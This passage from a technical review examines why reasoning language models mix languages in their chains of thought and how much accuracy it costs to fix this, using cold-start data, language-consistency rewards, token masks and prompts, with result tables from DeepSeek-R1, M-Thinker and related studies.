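DeepSeek did not publish a comparison that isolates how its seed traces affected language. Mofakhami and colleagues came close to one with Tiny Aya, a much smaller multilingual base model with 3.35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned two copies on the same data, except that the reasoning traces for one were only in English, while those for the other also included 44 other languages. Neither copy went through reinforcement learning. They then asked both models questions in languages other than English and used a language classifier to count the traces written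 mainly in the question's language.

| Benchmark | Trained on English traces | Trained on multilingual traces |
|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 96.5% |
| PolyMath (harder mathematics) | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| MIST-OEG (open-ended writing) | 10.5% | 95.2% |
| Marco-Bench-MIF (following instructions) | 7.9% | 96.8% |
| GlobalPIQA (everyday physical knowledge) | 28.4% | 98.3% |
| Macaron-MCQ (cultural knowledge) | 15.2% | 93.8% |

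With the same base model and problems, the language of the examples almost completely determined the language of the reasoning. Accuracy on non-English questions fell by at most two or three points on five of the benchmarks, but from 18.6% to 11.1% on PolyMath. The classifier assigns each trace a single main language, so the table doesn't show how often the models switched languages for a phrase or a sentence.

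Relatively few examples are enough. Mofakhami and colleagues used about 286,000 translated traces in all, mostly 3,000 to 5,000 per language, alongside roughly 2.2 million English ones. The model also doesn't need examples in every language. In a smaller experiment, the researchers tested languages that had no traces in the training data. On MGSM, the share of traces in the question's language was 14% after training on English and one other language, 35% with two others and 60% with ten. The models had apparently learned a general habit of reasoning in the language of the question.

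Ordinary question-and-answer examples without traces strengthened this habit. When these examples went from zero to 10% of the training mix, in-language reasoning on MGSM rose from 46% to 89% for languages without example traces, and accuracy rose from 49% to 67%. A share of 20% to 30% worked best. At around 40%, the model increasingly skipped the trace and answered directly.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports the same failure when half the data contain no reasoning. Models trained on both halves in a single pass left the trace empty on 23.6% of the questions they were supposed to reason about. When models trained on the reasoning half first and then on the full mixture, the rate fell to between 0% and 1.3%. General samples make up 22% of DeepSeek's second dataset, which is within the range that worked for Mofakhami and colleagues, although some of these samples do contain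 traces.

Mofakhami and colleagues also tried two ways to add languages with less compute. They first trained a separate model for each group of languages and averaged the models' parameters. The merged model was accurate but went back to reasoning in English. They also took a finished English reasoning model and continued its training on traces in other languages. This model kept to the question's language very well, but it lost accuracy and sometimes used unexpected languages in its traces. Mixing all the data from the start gave the best balance of accuracy and language consistency, and when the resulting model failed to reason in the question's language, it consistently used English instead. DeepSeek's second supervised stage similarly trains the base model on all its data at once.

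### What lasts through reinforcement learning

These results describe models straight after supervised fine-tuning, when the effect of the examples should be strongest. Mofakhami and colleagues cite a study by Park and colleagues (2026), which found that when later reinforcement learning rewarded only correct answers, traces collapsed towards English as accuracy rose. The collapse was worst in languages with little training data, and it was largely irreversible. If the drift is that hard to reverse, a developer who relies on cold-start data alone has to catch it early.

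Other habits can last longer. Pang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each with and without a cold start on 10,000 correct mathematics traces from DeepSeek-R1. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, logic and other tasks. They rewarded only correct answers and set no penalty for moving away from a reference model, so nothing in the training protected the style of the examples.

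The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini look for four habits in the final traces: setting subgoals, going through cases, backtracking and verifying. Nearly all the traces set subgoals, with or without a cold start. In some areas, the models that had a cold start backtracked or verified about as often as models that had also gone through an extra stage of reinforcement learning on mathematics. For example, Qwen backtracked about as often on questions about tables, although its cold-start examples were all mathematics problems. Average scores were also higher with the cold start, at 57.7 against 55.1 for Qwen and 47.0 against 41.9 for Llama.

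Pang and colleagues conclude that a cold start quickly teaches surface-level patterns of reasoning, while reinforcement learning turns them into better results. Their measure can't show whether the patterns help a reader, because a trace may count as verifying even if the check it announces is muddled.

Developers have tried different kinds of examples, usually to improve accuracy. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) compares several ways to prepare a model for reinforcement learning on eight kinds of puzzle, including no warm-up, training on traces that a model wrote itself, and training on artificial traces with a controlled amount of backtracking. The artificial traces substantially improved results on problems with very many combinations to search. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) describes a cold start for Huawei's 7-billion-parameter model with tens of thousands of long traces, which people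 helped to refine. Huawei deliberately varied their linguistic style, whereas DeepSeek had used a single style. Huawei wanted to give the model an initial ability to notice and correct its own errors, and to make reinforcement learning more stable.

None of these comparisons directly tests whether more readable examples lead to more legible traces after reinforcement learning. A direct test would first train models on examples of differing clarity, then put them through the same reinforcement learning and have readers grade the traces by trying to follow the argument. The SPAR project provides a partial answer, since it found nonsensical tokens in models that could have inherited a reasoning style from DeepSeek-R1.

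## Does mixing languages help a model reason?

Suppressing language mixing should reduce a model's accuracy if switching languages helps it solve problems, but not if mixing is only a by-product of training. An increase in mixing during training doesn't show whether it helps, because GRPO reinforces mixing whenever mixed traces are correct more often, whatever the reason. To find out, researchers have blocked switches, forced them, and trained models on deliberately mixed traces.

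Li and colleagues argue that mixing languages helps a model reason. They compare models at different stages of training, then report two experiments with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba.

### Where mixing appears in training

Li and colleagues tested the models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, in English and Chinese. The finished models showed almost no language mixing on English questions. The table shows the results for Chinese questions.

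| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction only | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reinforcement learning on correctness | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Reinforcement learning on correctness | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
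| DeepSeek-V3 | Fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on correctness | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same, with a language-consistency reward | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Language mixing is rare in models fine-tuned on human-approved text and much more common in the QwQ models. Longer traces don't explain the difference, since QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages about once every 217 tokens and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct about once every 1,987. But the models in each family differ in more than one stage of training, and Li and colleagues describe their claim that reinforcement learning promotes mixing as preliminary. They suggest that Alibaba may have added a language constraint before releasing QwQ-32B, which mixes languages less than the preview.

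DeepSeek's R1-Zero mixed languages on fewer problems than R1, even though R1's training was supposed to reduce mixing. Li and colleagues suggest that their sampling method may be responsible. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, while DeepSeek sampled more randomly during training. When R1-Zero did mix languages, it switched about twice per problem, compared with about 16 times for R1, but a larger share of R1-Zero's text was not in Chinese. Apparently R1-Zero moved into English for long stretches, while R1 inserted many short pieces. R1's pattern fits its training, because its language-consistency reward penalizes short switches only slightly.

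Li and colleagues also followed a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, Tina, through training. Its developers started from a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it with GRPO. On English questions, 25% of Tina's responses mixed languages at the start, 73% after 800 steps, and 100% by step 1,800. At step 800, mixed-language responses averaged a score of 0.68 and monolingual ones 0.44.

Li and colleagues write that mixed-language responses consistently scored higher than monolingual ones, but at step 1,200 the mixed responses averaged 0.56 and the monolingual ones 0.61. Neither result is reliable, because the published figures are consistent with a sample of 64 responses at each checkpoint, only nine of them monolingual at step 1,200. Li and colleagues also appear to have compared each type of response with the average for the whole checkpoint. If so, mixed responses could have scored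 higher merely because they were more common on easier questions.

### Blocking English in Chinese traces

When QwQ-32B-Preview switches to English, it most often inserts a short phrase that is more precise or compact than the Chinese. For example, it describes division by zero as "undefined", which is one token, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous. It also uses English technical terms and set phrases such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer". On some hard problems it switches to English entirely, but often still fails to solve them.

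Li and colleagues tested whether the language switches matter by blocking them with a mask, which removes some tokens from those the model can choose at each step. With English words masked, QwQ-32B-Preview had to write its whole trace in Chinese. Its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, a net loss of 28 problems. A difference at least this large would be very unlikely if the mask had no effect (p = 0.0017).

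The mask clearly harmed the model, but not necessarily because English is useful for reasoning. If the model has a 90% chance of writing "undefined" next, the mask makes it choose from the remaining 10%. It then has to continue from text that it would rarely have written, and that it had little practice reasoning from in training. A set phrase may also trigger a useful habit. If the model has learned to check its work after writing "wait a minute", blocking those words could prevent the check, even though a model trained on the equivalent Chinese phrase would do just as well.

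A control experiment could separate these explanations by blocking likely Chinese words as often as the mask blocked English ones, forcing the model to use other Chinese words. If accuracy fell as far, the loss would come from the interference rather than the missing English. Li and colleagues report no such control, but they acknowledge that hard masking may itself reduce performance.

The same mask raised accuracy instead of lowering it on 118 fill-in-the-blank questions from the Gaokao, the Chinese college entrance examination. QwQ-32B-Preview did better on these questions when it could write only Chinese than when it could mix languages. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where questions of this type probably appear mostly in Chinese. When allowed to mix, the model still switched to English by default, although its Chinese reasoning was better for these questions.

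A more selective mask can remove most unwanted mixing with little loss of performance. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that predicts which groups of languages are appropriate for the next token and masks the others only when the model might otherwise pick them. On a translation test, the gate cut the share of responses from Qwen3-30B-A3B, another Alibaba model, that contained unwanted Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%. The paper reports no harm to task performance across several models, including reasoning models on programming problems. The gate allows ordinary uses of a second language, such as technical terms, so it removes fewer potentially useful switches than a complete ban on English.

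They also found a reason why some switches may be accidental. The score that determines a token's probability is

`score_i = ‖h‖ · ‖e_i‖ · cos(h, e_i)`

Here h is a vector that represents the model's current state, and e_i is the vector for token i. The cosine measures how closely their directions match, and so how well the token fits the context. But when the cosine is positive, a longer token vector also increases the score. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens are among the 5% of tokens with the longest vectors, compared with 0.14% of tokens from languages with less training data. A Chinese token can therefore score higher than a Hebrew one that fits the context better. Zhang and colleagues note that vector length can't explain mixing between English and Chinese, because both languages have many long vectors. It is a more plausible cause of stray Chinese characters in Hebrew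 or Thai text than of the switches in QwQ-32B-Preview.

### Testing individual switches

A complete ban does not distinguish between switches. Li and colleagues also tested individual switches by generating the rest of the response twice, once with the switch and once without. They called a switch beneficial if only the version with it reached the right answer, and harmful if only the version without it did. They applied the same test to switches they forced at points where the model assigned substantial probability to both languages.

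Most language switches made no difference. Of 2,144 switches in the MATH500 test data, about 1,700 were neutral, 241 beneficial and just over 200 harmful. The Gaokao test data contained 394 neutral, 86 beneficial and 73 harmful switches. Some of the effects may be accidental, since changing one word early in a long trace can alter the reasoning that follows. Even replacing a word with a synonym in the same language might sometimes change whether the answer is correct.

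If beneficial switches follow a pattern, however, a program should be able to predict them. Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small network that reads the model's activations, to sort switches into the three classes. During generation, the probe blocked natural switches it classed as harmful and added switches it classed as beneficial. Across five random divisions of the data into training and test problems, accuracy rose on average by 1.62 points on MATH500 and 2.92 points on the Gaokao questions, with standard deviations of 1.01 and 2.12.

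These gains are better evidence for mixing than the results of the complete ban, because the probe improved on the model's normal behaviour. On the Gaokao questions, where Chinese alone did better than unrestricted mixing, about two-thirds of the probe's interventions still promoted English. But the gains are small. Each Gaokao test set had about 24 problems, so one problem was worth about 4 points, more than the average gain. The probe's score for choosing the right interventions was also indistinguishable from zero on Gaokao. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, a probe trained on Gaokao questions gained 3.33 points, or one problem, and a probe trained on MATH500 gained nothing.

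### Difficulty and the apparent harm from mixing

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) conclude the opposite, that mixing languages "significantly decreases reasoning ability". They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who always tells the truth (knights) and who always lies (knaves). They then compared the rewards of responses with and without particular words, and found that responses with certain foreign words generally scored lower.

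This is only a correlation, and difficulty could explain it. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models in six languages on the same kind of puzzle, with two to eight characters. The study identified the main language of each line in the traces and measured how varied the languages were. Mixing mostly increased with the number of characters. A hard puzzle can therefore produce both more foreign words and more wrong answers, even if the foreign words do no harm.

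Another result in *Logic-RL* shows how little such correlations can prove. Responses containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than average, while those containing "reevaluate" scored lower, even though the hyphen itself can't affect a model's logic. Xie and colleagues note that the unhyphenated spelling hardly ever appeared, and suggest that the model may do better with words that were common in its training data. Chinese words became more frequent in the English responses during the first 1,800 training steps, while the model was getting better at the puzzles. This fits poorly with the idea that mixing seriously impaired this model, though it doesn't show that the Chinese words helped.

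Wang and colleagues found the most language mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. The models mostly kept to the question's language when it was English or Chinese, but often brought English or Chinese into their traces for Arabic, French, Hindi and Japanese questions. Their final answers matched the question's language more consistently than their traces did.

The pattern also appeared in multiple-choice questions on 18 subjects. For a 70-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the measure of mixing rose from 0.11 in elementary mathematics to 0.32 in high-school and 0.39 in college mathematics. There was more mixing in science and mathematics than in the humanities, although accuracy was similar. Lines full of formulas are hard to assign to a language, which may inflate the figures for technical subjects.

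### Restricting the trace to one script

Wang and colleagues then masked all but their chosen scripts in the trace, while leaving the model free to answer in any script. They tested three models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning smaller Llama and Qwen models on R1's output. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the puzzles. Han script consists of Chinese characters, which Japanese also uses.

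| Question | No restriction | Question's own script | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 31% | 29% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
| Hindi | 35% | 5% | 59% | 39% | 57% |
| Japanese | 32% | 33% | 53% | 31% | 45% |
| English | 83% | 82% | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| French | 70% | 71% | 71% | 51% | 71% |
| Chinese | 66% | 65% | 56% | 65% | 66% |

The models did far better on Arabic, Hindi and Japanese questions when they could write only in Latin script, which for these models mainly means English. Restricting them to Chinese characters helped a good deal with Arabic and slightly with Hindi. It made no difference on average for Japanese, because a gain in one model cancelled losses in the other two.

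These improvements came from reducing the models' freedom to mix. Allowing both Latin and Han scripts gave lower averages than Latin alone for all three languages, which suggests that variety itself wasn't useful. One exception was the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 81% on Arabic questions when it could use Arabic and Han scripts, compared with 49% when it could use only Latin.

The results for English, French and Chinese also bear on the earlier masking experiment. Restricting these traces to the question's own script changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the mask itself did little harm. However, the models seldom switched scripts, at least on the English and Chinese questions, so the mask rarely had anything to block. QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages on 77.4% of the Chinese mathematics problems, and a mask would interfere with it much more often.

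For Hindi, accuracy fell to 5% when the models had to reason in Devanagari, Hindi's script. The mask probably contributed by forcing them to write unfamiliar text, but the models may also be poor at reasoning in Hindi. To see which script the models used internally, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into the token the model would produce if the computation stopped there. With Hindi questions, Latin tokens dominated most layers of the 70-billion-parameter model, and Devanagari appeared only near the end. As the puzzles got harder, Latin became more common in both the layers and the traces. This supports the view that the switches reflect a preference for the model's better-trained language, though it doesn't show that each switch improves the answer.

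### Mixing by design

Developers can also decide in advance what each language should do. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a larger model reason mostly in English while leaving names, quotations and key terms in Korean. They kept only traces in which 5% to 20% of the characters were Korean. They used supervised fine-tuning to train two small models on English-only, Korean-only or mixed traces. Because the models learned their assigned style during training, this comparison avoids the sudden interference caused by a mask.

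| Model and test | English traces | Korean traces | Mixed traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, Korean language and culture | 50.3 | 40.6 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, mathematics | 48.1 | 25.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B, general knowledge | 52.2 | 42.5 | 53.0 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, Korean language and culture | 66.2 | 67.2 | 74.6 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, mathematics | 60.5 | 31.8 | 57.4 |
| Kanana-1.5-8B, general knowledge | 64.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 |

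Both models did much worse in mathematics when they reasoned only in Korean. Adding Korean terms to English reasoning clearly helped with questions about Korean language and culture. Son and colleagues had found that models reasoning in English often mistranslate such questions and drift from their meaning. In mathematics, Gemma did better with mixed traces, while Kanana did better with English-only traces. The general-knowledge scores for mixed and English traces were within a point of each other. Each figure comes from a single evaluation, so differences that small may be noise.

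The mixed traces follow a fixed pattern, with the reasoning in English and the question's wording kept in Korean. Their success therefore provides little evidence about the unplanned language switches that appear in reinforcement learning. But it shows that a mixed trace can be better than a trace in either language alone, especially when the question contains terms that don't translate well.

### A strong language versus frequent switching

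Mixing languages can mean doing most of the reasoning in a language the model handles well, or going back and forth within sentences. Two traces can each be half English and half Swahili but differ greatly in how often they switch. In one, the model might translate the question, reason in English and explain the result in Swahili, while in the other it changes language every few words.

In *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, Lin and Jurgens (2026) measured these features separately in 80,532 responses from three reasoning models and 120 fine-tuned versions of them. The questions were in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. After adjusting for differences between models, languages and questions, they found that responses mainly in English were more likely to be correct than those mainly in the question's language. The estimated effect would raise a 50% chance of a correct answer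 to about 61%.

Among mixed traces, those with a more even balance of languages were more often correct. Frequent switching was weakly associated with wrong answers, but an earlier analysis of about 7,000 traces found no significant effect. Traces were also more often correct when the switched words had the right meaning, but slightly less often when the switches read more smoothly. Lin and Jurgens used another language model to score meaning and fluency, and its fluency ratings agreed only moderately with existing scores for mixed-language text.

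These are correlations, but their fine-tuning experiments support the same conclusion. Training the models to translate ordinary sentences into English, with no reasoning examples, raised accuracy by 1.7 points in Amharic, Igbo, Swahili and Yoruba. It also made language switches less frequent and more accurate in meaning. Training on mixed-language reasoning traces hardly changed how the models switched. Lin and Jurgens had already observed that switches often translate parts of the question or quote its original wording, so better translation may help a model restate the problem in a language it reasons well in.

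This distinction also explains much of the conflict in Li and colleagues' results. With English questions, QwQ-32B-Preview reasoned almost entirely in English and solved 92.6% of MATH500. With Chinese questions, it solved 90.6% when it could mix languages freely and about 85% when English was masked. On the Gaokao questions, where Chinese was the stronger language, Chinese-only reasoning beat mixed reasoning. In both cases, the best result came from traces almost entirely in the stronger language. Changing a question's language may also change its difficulty, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it gives little reason to think that switching languages itself caused most of the benefit.

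Suppressing mixing should therefore harm reasoning most when the model reasons poorly in the target language. A reward for Hindi traces keeps the model from using English, while a reward for English traces may remove only scattered Chinese phrases. Unlike a mask, though, a reward changes the model gradually, so the model can learn to write in the target language what it previously wrote in another.

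## How much accuracy do the fixes cost?

A fix's effect on accuracy is the difference in accuracy between a model trained with it and one trained the same way without it. Scores from before and after a whole training pipeline don't measure this, because other parts of the training also raise or lower accuracy. DeepSeek made the matched comparison for its language-consistency reward but published none for its cold-start data.

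### DeepSeek's test of the language reward

The test appears in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. DeepSeek used R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that it had fine-tuned on the same cold-start data as R1. This model also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained it for about 5,000 steps, once with the language-consistency reward and once without.

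The share of words in the target language gradually fell without the language-consistency reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, accuracy was comparable in mathematics and slightly lower in programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer the more readable output.

DeepSeek published the results only as curves, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but the graphs' axes give rough limits. The language-consistency axis runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even the model trained without the reward apparently kept at least 86% of its words in the target language. Throughout training, both models scored between 38% and 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and between 45% and 62.5% on AIME.

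The test therefore measures how much accuracy is lost by preventing a mild drift in a small model that had already learned from readable traces. Making the traces of a model like R1-Zero readable could lower accuracy more. DeepSeek doesn't explain the slight difference in programming. It doesn't give the languages of the training questions or repeat the runs, so the difference could be chance. The difference could also arise if the reward counts quoted code as English.

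The main *DeepSeek-R1* paper cites this test when it says the reward causes "a slight degradation in the model's performance". That evidence comes from the 7-billion-parameter model, not from R1, which is almost a hundred times larger.

### What the cold start takes away

*DeepSeek-R1* also reports scores for each stage of the R1 pipeline. Dev1 is the model after the cold start, Dev2 after the first reinforcement learning stage, and Dev3 after the second round of supervised fine-tuning. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for high-school students, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

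| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (rating) | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |

Dev1 scores 19 points below R1-Zero on AIME and 30 points below it on CNMO. DeepSeek attributes the weaker reasoning to the small size of the cold-start dataset. Dev1 was trained from the base model, not from R1-Zero, and AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 59.0% after training on the cold-start examples. Dev1 scores lower than R1-Zero because a few thousand examples taught the base model less mathematics than R1-Zero's 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning did.

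The scores after reinforcement learning are better evidence of any lasting loss of accuracy. Dev2, trained with the language-consistency reward, recovers most of the difference on AIME and about half on CNMO. The final R1 beats R1-Zero on AIME, MATH-500 and both programming benchmarks, but remains about 9 points behind on CNMO and 4 on GPQA Diamond. It also scores slightly lower on all three Chinese-language benchmarks that DeepSeek used, by 0.3 to 2.7 points.

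Readable reasoning may have contributed to these losses, but R1-Zero also had much more reinforcement learning. Its training took about 101,000 GPU hours, compared with 41,000 for R1. After step 8,200, DeepSeek let R1-Zero write up to 65,536 tokens per response, and its performance jumped. In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, the limit was 32,768. The training questions, the supervised data and the other rewards also changed between stages, so no two columns of the table differ only in the cold start or only in the language reward.

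Zhang and colleagues, who built M-Thinker, tested a cold start more directly by comparing the same models before and after fine-tuning. They took two small reasoning models that DeepSeek had derived from R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on about 20,000 correct traces in Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai. Average accuracy in those languages fell from 34.8% to 19.2% for the smaller model and from 58.6% to 54.9% for the larger one.

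The smaller model's loss of accuracy didn't last. After reinforcement learning, it got 35.6% of the answers right with the cold start and 33.6% without it. Pang and colleagues also found higher final scores when reinforcement learning followed a cold start. A drop in accuracy right after fine-tuning is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy after reinforcement learning.

### A strict reward in five languages

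M-Thinker's reward combines a strict language penalty with extra credit for agreeing with the model's own English solution. To measure how this reward affects accuracy, Zhang and colleagues also trained one version of each model with a reward for correct answers alone and another with a small language bonus modelled on Mistral's. All three versions used the same questions in the first round of reinforcement learning, and M-Thinker then had a second round.

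They tested the models on MMATH, a set of 374 mathematics problems in ten languages. They scored correctness and language separately, using the same strict language test as the reward. The table gives average percentages for the five training languages.

| Model | Training | Consistent | Correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None (original model) | 6.0 | 34.8 | 3.9 |
| 1.5B | Correct answers only | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
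| 1.5B | Language bonus of 0.1 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B | M-Thinker, one round | 99.2 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| 1.5B | M-Thinker, two rounds | 99.5 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| 7B | None (original model) | 8.3 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
| 7B | Correct answers only | 0.0 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| 7B | Language bonus of 0.1 | 76.0 | 56.6 | 43.1 |
| 7B | M-Thinker, one round | 99.2 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| 7B | M-Thinker, two rounds | 99.4 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

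Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method "almost overcomes the trade-off" between consistency and accuracy. They point out that after two rounds, M-Thinker gives correct answers in the right language more often than the original model gives correct answers in any language (61.7% versus 58.6% for the 7B model). The result is useful to anyone who needs answers in those languages, but the original model had none of M-Thinker's additional training.

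M-Thinker is less accurate than a model with the same amount of reinforcement learning, by about 14 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 9 points at 7 billion. After its second round, it is still less accurate than the model that had one round with a reward for correct answers alone.

These figures include the benefit of an extra reward based on comparing each trace with an English solution. When Zhang and colleagues removed that reward from the 1.5B model, accuracy fell from 35.6% to 31.7%. The strict language reward by itself therefore lowered accuracy by about 18 points, and the comparison with English recovered about 4 of them. They didn't report the same test for the 7B model.

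The version with the small bonus gives further evidence that the language of the trace causes the loss. At 7 billion parameters, the bonus got the model to respond consistently in four of the five languages, but consistency in Korean stayed at zero. Compared with training on correct answers alone, accuracy fell by about 5 points in Portuguese, 8 in French, 16 in Thai and 19 in Japanese, but rose by nearly 2 in Korean. All five languages shared the same training run and reward, yet accuracy fell only where the model changed the language of its responses.

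The combined score can hide how much accuracy a developer gives up. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later release of R1, answered 72.2% of the questions in these five languages correctly, compared with 61.8% for M-Thinker. But only about half of its responses were in the right language throughout, so its combined score was 45.9%, below M-Thinker's 61.7%. Which model is better depends on whether the user needs to read the trace.

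### Why the cost can be so large

The language reward may lower accuracy because it makes reinforcement learning less effective, or because it keeps the model from using an ability it already has in English. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the second explanation. It is an earlier version of *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, and both report the same Ukrainian experiment, in which a small Llama model almost entirely stopped reasoning in Ukrainian.

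Park and colleagues trained that model on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in Ukrainian. Rewarding only correct answers raised its accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K test questions by 17.1 points, to 70.9%, and on the harder MATH500 problems in Ukrainian by 12.0 points, to 47.6%. The same training raised accuracy on the English versions by only 0.6 and 1.7 points. Most of the Ukrainian gain therefore seems to come from switching to English, in which the model could already do the mathematics.

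A language-consistency reward blocked that switch in this experiment, keeping the Ukrainian share high, but it also reduced the gain in accuracy. Park and colleagues report the size of the loss inconsistently, as almost 5 to 10 percentage points in the abstract but as up to about 30% of the gain in the list of contributions. On the Ukrainian arithmetic test, 30% of the 17.1-point gain would be about 5 points, the bottom of the abstract's range. The paper's graphs compare training with and without the reward, and they show the same kind of loss in Korean.

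The researchers also tried to keep the traces in Ukrainian without changing the reward. In two runs, they made word sampling less random during training. One limited the model to the most likely words that together made up 80% of the probability, and the other lowered the temperature to 0.8. In a third run, they trained the model on a mix of Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English questions. The first row of the table is derived from the gains Park and colleagues report.

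| Training | GSM8K accuracy | Ukrainian words on GSM8K | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 97.9% | 35.6% |
| Ukrainian questions, no restriction | 70.9% | 0.3% | 47.6% |
| Only the most likely words | 64.2% | 81.9% | 35.8% |
| Lower temperature | 65.6% | 81.2% | 37.4% |
| Four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% | 33.2% |

All three methods kept about 80% of the words in Ukrainian and still improved the model's arithmetic by roughly 10 to 12 points. But on the harder problems in MATH500, they barely improved on the original model, and the four-language version scored lower. Switching to English helped with both arithmetic and harder problems. Some of the loss may come from the methods themselves, because less random sampling gives the model fewer approaches to learn from.

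This also explains how a language reward can appear not to reduce accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model in the same study kept 99.3% of its words in Ukrainian on the arithmetic test without any language reward, so adding one would have changed its language and accuracy little. The model answered only 39.7% of the Ukrainian questions correctly, compared with 75.4% of the English ones. It might have done much better on the Ukrainian questions if it had switched to reasoning in English, but training on these problems didn't lead it to do so.

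Harder training problems can make a model switch languages. When Park and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on arithmetic in Korean, 88% of its words on MATH500 were in Korean and it solved 25.7% of the problems. After they added harder mathematics and trained it for twice as many steps, the Korean share fell to 2.1% and accuracy rose to 46.7%. The extra data and training account for some of that improvement. Still, a developer who tests a language reward only on easy problems may underestimate how much it reduces accuracy, because the model is less likely to switch languages on those problems.

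### Asking for a language without training

A developer can also try to set the reasoning language after training. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, first told six models which language to reason in, but the models often used another one. On AIME problems, a 32-billion-parameter model derived from R1 used the requested language only 46% of the time. When asked to reason in French about French questions, it wrote English traces 97% of the time. When asked for Japanese on Japanese questions, it mostly wrote Chinese.

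The researchers then started the trace themselves with the sentence "By request, I will start thinking in [language]," written in the requested language, and the model continued from there. This raised the rate for the 32B model to 98%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. The next table gives accuracy before and after adding the sentence, averaged over 11 languages. Skywork-OR1 is another family of reasoning models.

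| Model | School mathematics (MGSM) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 50.5 → 48.9 | 25.5 → 19.2 | 17.4 → 8.3 |
| R1-Distill 14B | 68.1 → 63.9 | 40.5 → 29.1 | 27.2 → 14.4 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 70.2 → 71.7 | 40.3 → 33.4 | 25.5 → 17.0 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 57.3 → 51.7 | 26.6 → 23.4 | 31.2 → 17.2 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 75.4 → 71.9 | 53.6 → 39.8 | 44.8 → 29.6 |

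Accuracy losses are small in school mathematics and much larger on the AIME problems, which again suggests that reasoning in another language reduces accuracy more on hard problems. Another reason for the difference is that the R1-Distill 32B model already used the requested language 94% of the time on the school problems, so the opening sentence had few traces to change.

Qi and colleagues write that the accuracy loss shrinks as models grow. On AIME, the largest models do lose a smaller share of their correct answers, about a third for both 32B models compared with 45% to 52% for the 7B and 14B models. In percentage points, larger models don't consistently lose less. The Skywork 32B model loses 15 points, the most in the table, partly because it had more correct answers to lose.

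These results don't show how much a language reward would reduce accuracy at that size, because neither an opening sentence nor a mask trains the model in the language. Qi and colleagues tested a small amount of such training by fine-tuning R1-Distill 7B on 100 or 250 mathematics examples in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. They report that even 100 examples made the model follow the requested language more often, but that accuracy was still lower.

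### Costs by language

Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest comparison across languages, because their accuracy-only models and M-Thinker were trained on the same questions in the first round. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMATH after that round, regardless of the response language.

| Language | 1.5B, correct answers only | 1.5B, M-Thinker | 7B, correct answers only | 7B, M-Thinker |
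|---|---|---|---|---|
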